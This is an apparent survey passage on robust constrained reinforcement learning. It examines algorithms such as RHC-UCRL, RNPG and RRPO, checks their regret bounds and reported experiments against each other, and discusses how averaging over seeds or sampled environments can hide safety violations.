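In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026), the uncertainty comes from another agent whose actions affect the transitions. Their example is a car merging into a busy lane, where an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it. The next state is $f(s,a,\bar a)$ plus random noise, where $a$ is the car's action, $\bar a$ is the other driver's action and $f$ is unknown. If $f$ were known, each opponent policy would define one kernel in an uncertainty set, and the worst kernel in an RCMDP already depends on the policy. An uncertainty set could therefore describe an opponent who reacts to the policy, although Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh argue that it can't. The new difficulty is that the algorithm has to learn $f$ while it searches for a policy.

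The algorithm, RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence Reinforcement Learning), keeps a prediction of $f$ with an error band around it. For a policy $\pi$ and an opponent $\bar\pi$, let $J_n^{\text{low}}$ and $J_n^{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest costs under any dynamics within the band. "Hallucinated" refers to an imaginary control that picks the dynamics within the band. Written for costs, with $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, each episode $t$ uses

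$$\pi_t\in\arg\min_\pi\max_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_0^{\text{low}}(\pi,\bar\pi)+\lambda\big(J_1^{\text{low}}(\pi,\bar\pi)-b_1\big)_+\Big],$$

$$\bar\pi_t\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}\Big[J_0^{\text{high}}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)+\lambda\big(J_1^{\text{high}}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)-b_1\big)_+\Big].$$

The algorithm chooses its own policy optimistically, because a policy that looks good under some plausible dynamics either is good or produces data that narrow the range of plausible dynamics. It chooses the opponent's policy pessimistically, so training concentrates on the reactions that could do the most damage. Because the algorithm runs both policies to update its model, it has to control the opponent during training, which is possible in a simulator but not on a public road.

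Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh pose a problem with separate opponents for the objective and the constraint, and they reject the usual Lagrangian because it merges the two. Their algorithm nevertheless uses one opponent for the penalised sum. The penalised sum works better than the ordinary sum because it gives no credit when the policy is safe under the chosen opponent. It is the robust Lagrangian of Bossens and Nitanda with the multiplier capped at $\lambda$. In the delivery example with known dynamics and $\lambda=30$, it leaves a worst-case hazard of about 2.07.

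The paper measures learning by two totals over $T$ episodes. Regret adds up how far each policy's worst-case objective cost is above that of the best safe policy. Cumulative violation adds up the excess over the limit, and safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. The regret is at most of order

$$(L_0+\lambda L_1)\,\beta_T^H\,C^H\,H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}.$$

Here $L_0$ and $L_1$ bound how quickly the two costs change with the state and actions, $\beta_T$ scales the error band, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. The constant $C$ depends on the smoothness of the dynamics, the error band and the policies. The bound on violation is similar, with $L_1(1+\alpha)$ in place of the first factor.

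Both bounds are meant to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the averages per episode tend to zero. The theorem sets the penalty weight to $\lambda=T^q$ for some $q$ between 0 and $1/2$, which multiplies the regret bound by $T^q$. The proof also allows a violation of order $1/\lambda$ in every episode. These violations add up to order $T^{1-q}$, which is included in the term $\alpha$ and not shown explicitly. If $\beta_T$ and $\Gamma_T$ grow only logarithmically, the best choice is $q=1/4$, which makes both totals of order $T^{3/4}$. Halving the average regret and violation then takes about 16 times as many episodes.

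The factor $C^H$ is a more serious limitation. If the dynamics and both policies have a Lipschitz constant of 1 (outputs change no faster than inputs), $C$ is at least $2\sqrt3\approx3.46$. $C^H$ is then at least about 250,000 for $H=10$ and $6\times10^{10}$ for $H=20$.

The violation bound also counts only the excess in the environment the opponent chose. In the delivery example with $\lambda=30$, environments A and B have the same penalised sum at the chosen policy. If the opponent picks A, the recorded violation is zero, although the hazard in B is 2.07. This gap is small for large $\lambda$, because a different opponent can lower the objective term by at most about $H$. Apart from model error, the unrecorded violation is therefore at most about $H/\lambda$.

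The theorem assumes both optimisation problems are solved exactly. The first is harder because it involves a policy, an opponent and imaginary dynamics at once. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh acknowledge that neither is easy to solve directly, and instead train neural networks by gradient steps. The regret and violation bounds don't cover this training, which can stop at a poor policy or miss the most damaging opponent.

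## What have simulated tests shown about worst-case safety?

Simulated tests are the main evidence that a trained policy is safe when no theorem covers it. If the model has only a handful of states, researchers can compute the policy's worst-case cost, and a cost below the limit proves the policy safe for that model. They can test a simulated robot against only some of the possible disturbances, so the highest cost they observe is a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

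### Random problems with a few states

Kitamura and colleagues (2024) tested the epigraph method on randomly generated problems with five constraints each, in three settings:

- seven states, four actions and an uncertainty set of five kernels, at $\gamma=0.995$;
- five states, three actions and an adversary penalised for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a nominal kernel, at $\gamma=0.99$;
- an ordinary CMDP, also at $\gamma=0.99$.

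The main baseline was a Lagrangian gradient method, and a second baseline averaged the action probabilities of all the policies this method had produced so far. Over 10 random seeds, the epigraph method quickly found safe policies with a low objective cost in all three settings. The Lagrangian method found no safe policy against the penalised adversary, and the averaged version found none with five kernels. The results appear only as plots, so the exact sizes of the violations are not available.

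The erratum to the same paper doesn't affect these tests, which measure the policies the method found and don't rely on the withdrawn theorem. The epigraph method came close to the optimum in the CMDP, the only setting where the optimum was known, from a linear programme. In the two robust settings, the tests show that the method's policies were safe and did better than the baselines, but not that they were near-optimal. A partial check of this would have taken little computation, since there are only 16,384 deterministic policies in the first setting and 243 in the second, and a good method should at least match the best safe one.

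The penalised adversary also makes the second setting harder to interpret, because different policies can face different uncertainty sets. With the penalty used here, the adversary's probabilities for two equally likely next states have a divergence of 0.11 from the nominal ones if the states' future costs differ by 2, and 0.33 if they differ by 4. A policy whose future costs vary more therefore faces a larger uncertainty set.

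A method can succeed on random problems even though the general problem is NP-hard, because NP-hardness only implies that every efficient method fails on some instances (unless P = NP). Independently drawn costs and transitions are unlikely to encode a difficult logical formula. The 3-SAT construction could provide harder tests with known answers. For example, a formula made of seven of the eight possible clauses on three variables gives an RCMDP with 11 states and seven constraints, in which only one combination of actions in the variable states is safe.

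### Comparing the single maximum with the epigraph method

Ganguly and colleagues compared their single-maximum method, RNPG, with the epigraph method on four small problems:

- In *river-swim*, a swimmer on six islands finds the highest reward on the most dangerous one.
- *Garnet* is a random problem with 15 states and 20 actions.
- *Frozen lake* and *garbage collection* take place on $4\times4$ grids with randomly placed hazards.

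They also tested neural-network versions on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. The baselines there included a non-robust constrained actor-critic and a robust version of CRPO, which switches between lowering the objective and repairing violations. The table shows their main figures. All the epigraph results for the four small problems use $\gamma=0.99$, the same discount factor as the RNPG runs.

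| Test and limit | Method | Reward | Constraint total | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim, at most 42.5 | RNPG | 102.1 | 42.2 | 49 |
| | Epigraph | 121.2 | 48.1 | 229 |
| Garnet, at least 90 | RNPG | 208.1 | 98.7 | 78 |
| | Epigraph | 100.6 | 108.3 | 316 |
| Frozen lake, at most 52.5 | RNPG | 109.2 | 39.2 | 160 |
| | Epigraph | 60.3 | 57.7 | 561 |
| Garbage collection, at most 52.5 | RNPG | 172.2 | 22.1 | 177 |
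| | Epigraph | 142.5 | 55.6 | 400 |
| CartPole, at most 200 | Actor-critic, not robust | 495.2 | 294.6 | 6,816 |
| | Single maximum | 494.8 | 177.8 | 5,976 |
| | Single maximum, natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 | 7,175 |
| | Robust CRPO | 488.1 | 213.5 | 4,276 |
| | Epigraph | 114.8 | 53.8 | 24,029 |

On the four small problems, RNPG meets every limit in the table and runs 2.3 to 4.7 times as fast as the epigraph method, which breaks three of the four limits. Ganguly and colleagues report a sixfold speed-up for river-swim, but that figure compares RNPG at a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$ with the epigraph method at 0.995. They average the run times over several runs but don't say how many.

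They attribute the difference in speed to the epigraph method's search over thresholds. But they gave the epigraph method ten thresholds with 100 policy updates each so that every method would make 1,000 updates. The search added no updates, so the time per update must differ for some other reason, perhaps in the implementation. They also attribute the longer run times at higher discount factors to a longer search, although the number of thresholds stayed at ten. Slower evaluation is a more likely cause, since value iteration needs about ten times as many rounds at $\gamma=0.99$ as at 0.9.

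The epigraph method may also have violated the constraints because it ran too few updates per threshold to minimise the largest violation. Kitamura and colleagues used between 1,000 and 10,000 updates per threshold, with smaller steps. The number of updates multiplied by the step size was 0.5 in each of their settings, but only 0.1 in the comparison with RNPG.

Whether some results count as safe depends on which limit is used. The list of settings gives a limit of 42 for river-swim instead of 42.5, which would make RNPG's 42.2 a violation. For garbage collection it gives 60 instead of 52.5, which would make the epigraph method's 55.6 safe. On frozen lake, the epigraph method's 57.7 exceeds the limit either way (the settings give 55), but the accompanying text describes all three tested methods as safe there.

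A bigger problem is that RNPG's reported rewards in river-swim, frozen lake and garbage collection (102.1, 109.2 and 172.2) are higher than the described setup allows. No step in these environments gives a reward above 1, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the discounted total cannot exceed 100. The reported figures must use a different scale or discount factor from the one described.

The hazards for river-swim don't fit the printed method either. The method's adversary multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{V/0.1}$, so a difference of 1 in future cost changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. From every island, whatever the swimmer does, the swimmer may drift towards the most dangerous island, where each step costs 0.9. The adversary would make that drift nearly certain, and every policy would have a worst-case hazard above 80. The reported values lie between 42 and 49. If 0.1 is instead the radius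 of the uncertainty set, as described in the text, the adversary is much weaker and could shift two equal probabilities only to about 0.72 and 0.28.

Ganguly and colleagues also say that their scale $\kappa$ needs no tuning, since $\kappa=50$ works on every problem. But they chose 50 because it gave safe policies on these same problems, so the tests don't show that it would be safe on a new one. The theory doesn't guarantee this either, since at $\gamma=0.99$, with costs of at most 1 per step, it allows a violation of up to 2 for $\kappa=50$.

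### A shorter path and a safer one

Ma and colleagues compared their RRPO algorithm with the non-robust CRPO on a $4\times6$ grid with $\gamma=0.99$. The agent has to reach a target without leaving the grid or stepping on a brown block. Either mistake adds 1 to the hazard, and the limit is 0.2. A short path runs close to the blocks and a longer one avoids them. During training every move succeeds, but in the test the agent sometimes slips. CRPO learned the short path and RRPO learned the long one. The paper again reports the results only as plots.

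This shows that planning for uncertainty can change the route as intended. Because the baseline ignored uncertainty, the comparison doesn't show that RRPO is better than other robust methods.

The uncertainty set is also a loose model of slipping. It contains every vector whose entries sum to one and that lies within a certain Euclidean distance of the nominal probabilities. As printed, this definition allows negative entries and lets the adversary move the agent to a cell on the other side of the grid. A slip probability $p$ spread evenly over three neighbouring cells lies at a distance of about $1.15p$, so the radius must be at least that large to cover the test, and it then also allows jumps that no slip could cause.

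### When action noise is an uncertain transition

Many tests in continuous control disturb the agent's actions or observations instead of changing the transition kernel. For actions, the difference is often only one of description. Suppose the agent chooses action $a$, but with probability $\delta$ an adversary who knows the state and the chosen action may replace it. If the adversary substitutes action $b$ with probability $q(b\mid s,a)$, the next state follows

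$$P'(\cdot\mid s,a)=(1-\delta)P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\delta\sum_b q(b\mid s,a)\,P(\cdot\mid s,b).$$

The adversary can choose $q$ separately for each state-action pair, so these kernels form a convex, (s,a)-rectangular set. Standard robust value iteration then works for a single cost. If the cost depends on the action actually carried out, the adversary changes the cost and the transition together, but each pair still requires only one small maximisation.

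In the delivery example, suppose the adversary can send the vehicle down the other route with probability 0.1. To maximise hazard, the adversary replaces "slow" with "fast", so a vehicle that chooses the fast route with probability $p$ takes it with probability $p+0.1(1-p)$. The limit now requires $p\le 0.259$. To maximise delay, the adversary replaces "fast" with "slow", and the worst-case delay rises from 7.33 to 7.53.

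Random noise with a known distribution is easier to handle. Suppose the vehicle accidentally takes the wrong route 10% of the time, whichever route it chooses. If it chooses the fast route with probability $p$, it takes that route with probability $0.1+0.8p$, so setting $p=0.292$ restores the original $1/3$ with no extra delay. Known noise turns each original kernel into a single new one. If the original kernel is known, the problem is therefore still an ordinary CMDP, and a policy trained for the new kernel needs no robustness to handle the noise.

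If a fault persists, such as a motor jamming for several steps, the adversary's choices at those steps depend on each other, so the uncertainty set is no longer rectangular. Adding the fault to the state restores rectangularity, provided the agent can observe the fault.

### Why a false observation is different

An attack on observations leaves the environment alone but makes the agent act as if it were somewhere else. Let $B(s)$ be the set of states the adversary can show the agent when the true state is $s$. The worst-case cost of a fixed policy then satisfies

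$$V(s)=\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Dynamic programming can evaluate this, but the adversary's options now depend on the policy. Suppose "left" is safe in state $y$, "right" is safe in state $z$, and the wrong action has a hazard of 1. If the adversary can swap the two observations, a policy that acts on the observation has a worst-case hazard of 1, while one that ignores it and tosses a coin has a hazard of $1/2$.

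No (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set that includes the true kernel can reproduce both figures. To give the first policy a hazard of 1, the set would have to include a kernel in which the correct action always fails. The wrong action already fails in the true environment, so the coin toss would then also have a hazard of 1. A guarantee for uncertain transitions therefore does not automatically cover false observations.

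The two kinds of disturbance are still related for a given policy. If its action probabilities at $s$ are within $\varepsilon$ in total variation of those at every state in $B(s)$, the attack can do no more harm than an adversary who replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the actions. This bound, like that of Andam and colleagues, is useless for a policy that has to change its action sharply.

Attacks can also be correlated over time, and TCRL, a method from 2026, addresses this case. For example, a sensor's error might lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the errors are independent and uniform, their average over 100 steps is usually within about 0.12 of zero. A constant error of 1 stays within the same bound at every step but never averages out, so a controller that handles independent noise well may still drift into danger. An exact worst case over all errors within the bound includes these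 correlated errors, which random sampling would almost never produce.

### Tests in continuous control

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues tested their R3C method on simulated robots whose physical properties differed from those in training. The tests were an early demonstration that neural networks can be trained with separate worst cases for reward and constraint cost. But because R3C trains on a discrete set of environments, success in those environments is little evidence that it works in the ones between them.

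In CartPole, Ganguly and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 0.04 to the next state during the test. The non-robust actor-critic exceeded the limit of 200 by 47%, whereas both single-maximum versions stayed below it with almost the same reward. This is good evidence that robust training helped against this disturbance. However, the natural-gradient version was only 1% below the limit, and it is hard to tell how reliable that margin is without a figure for the spread between runs.

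They state that only their own methods were safe, but the epigraph method's constraint total of 53.8 is also well below the limit, because the pole fell early. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so the average run lasted about 115 steps. At the same rate, a 495-step run would total about 232 and break the limit, so the total alone can make a failed controller look safe.

Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill without going too fast. Both RRPO and the non-robust CRPO reached the goal under normal gravity, but RRPO had much lower speeding costs when gravity was 20% stronger than in training. The "worst case" here was only this one change in gravity. The test didn't cover intermediate values, other parameters or gravity that varies during a run.

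A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, compared RRPO with two other robust methods. A robust policy gradient without a constraint ran fastest but used too much energy, and RRPO outperformed a robust Lagrangian method within the energy limit. This comparison is more informative than the grid-world one because all three methods account for uncertainty. The energy limit is hard to interpret because a discounted total of 0.25 at $\gamma=0.99$ allows an average of only 0.0025 per step, which is very strict unless the total has been rescaled.

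They also found that the reward of RRPO's final policy varied much less than that of a robust version of CRPO. But RRPO returns the best acceptable policy it has found, while CRPO picks one of its earlier policies at random. Changing only how CRPO chooses its final policy might remove much of the difference.

Bossens and Nitanda compared their mirror-descent method with robust constrained variants of two other algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and RMCPMD. They report significant improvements in penalised return, both on average and in the worst tested environment. Penalised return is the reward minus a weighted constraint violation, so a policy can score better without being safer. In the delivery example, suppose the score in each environment is the delay plus $w$ times the excess hazard, so lower is better. The safe optimum has a worst score of $22/3$. "Always fast" scores 6 in environment A and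 $2+2w$ in environment B, so its worst score is better for every $w$ below $8/3$, even though its hazard is twice the limit. Judging safety therefore requires the largest violation to be reported separately.

Wan and colleagues tested Fuz-RL with noise in the observations, the actions and the dynamics. It mostly scored better, which is relevant to someone who expects similar noise. The scores are weaker evidence for the claimed equivalence with an RCMDP, because an RCMDP's uncertain transitions do not represent noisy observations.

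### How averages and random samples hide violations

The limits in an RCMDP apply to expected costs, so a test can correctly average over many runs of one policy in one environment. Averaging over training seeds can hide an unsafe policy, because each seed produces a different policy. Suppose nine policies stay 0.5 below the limit and one exceeds it by 4. The average is 0.05 below the limit, but a company that trains once has a one in ten chance of deploying the unsafe policy. The average describes a mixture policy that draws one of the ten at random. The test should report how many of the trained policies exceeded a limit and by how much.

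Averaging hazard over environments does not test worst-case safety. Suppose the probability of an icy day in the delivery example can be anything from 0 to 1, and a tester draws it uniformly. "Always fast" has an average hazard of exactly 2 and passes, although its hazard is 4 if ice is certain. Using the highest hazard among ten draws is better but still optimistic, because the largest of ten uniform draws is $10/11$ on average. With that value as the worst case, the tester would accept $p=0.4$, which has a true worst-case hazard of 2.2.

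The gap grows with the number of uncertain quantities. Suppose a model has 20 uncertain transition probabilities, and the worst kernel sets each to the top of its range. The chance that a random draw puts all 20 in the top tenth of their ranges is $10^{-20}$. If a policy is safe in 100 randomly drawn environments, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it is unsafe in at most about 3% of environments drawn the same way. This bound is useful if the real environment comes from the same distribution, but it doesn't limit how badly the policy could violate the constraint in the worst environment.

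An adversary trained to search for damaging disturbances finds worse cases than random sampling does, if the search works. A successful attack proves that a policy is unsafe, but an attack may fail only because the search got stuck, as Li and colleagues saw on small grid worlds.
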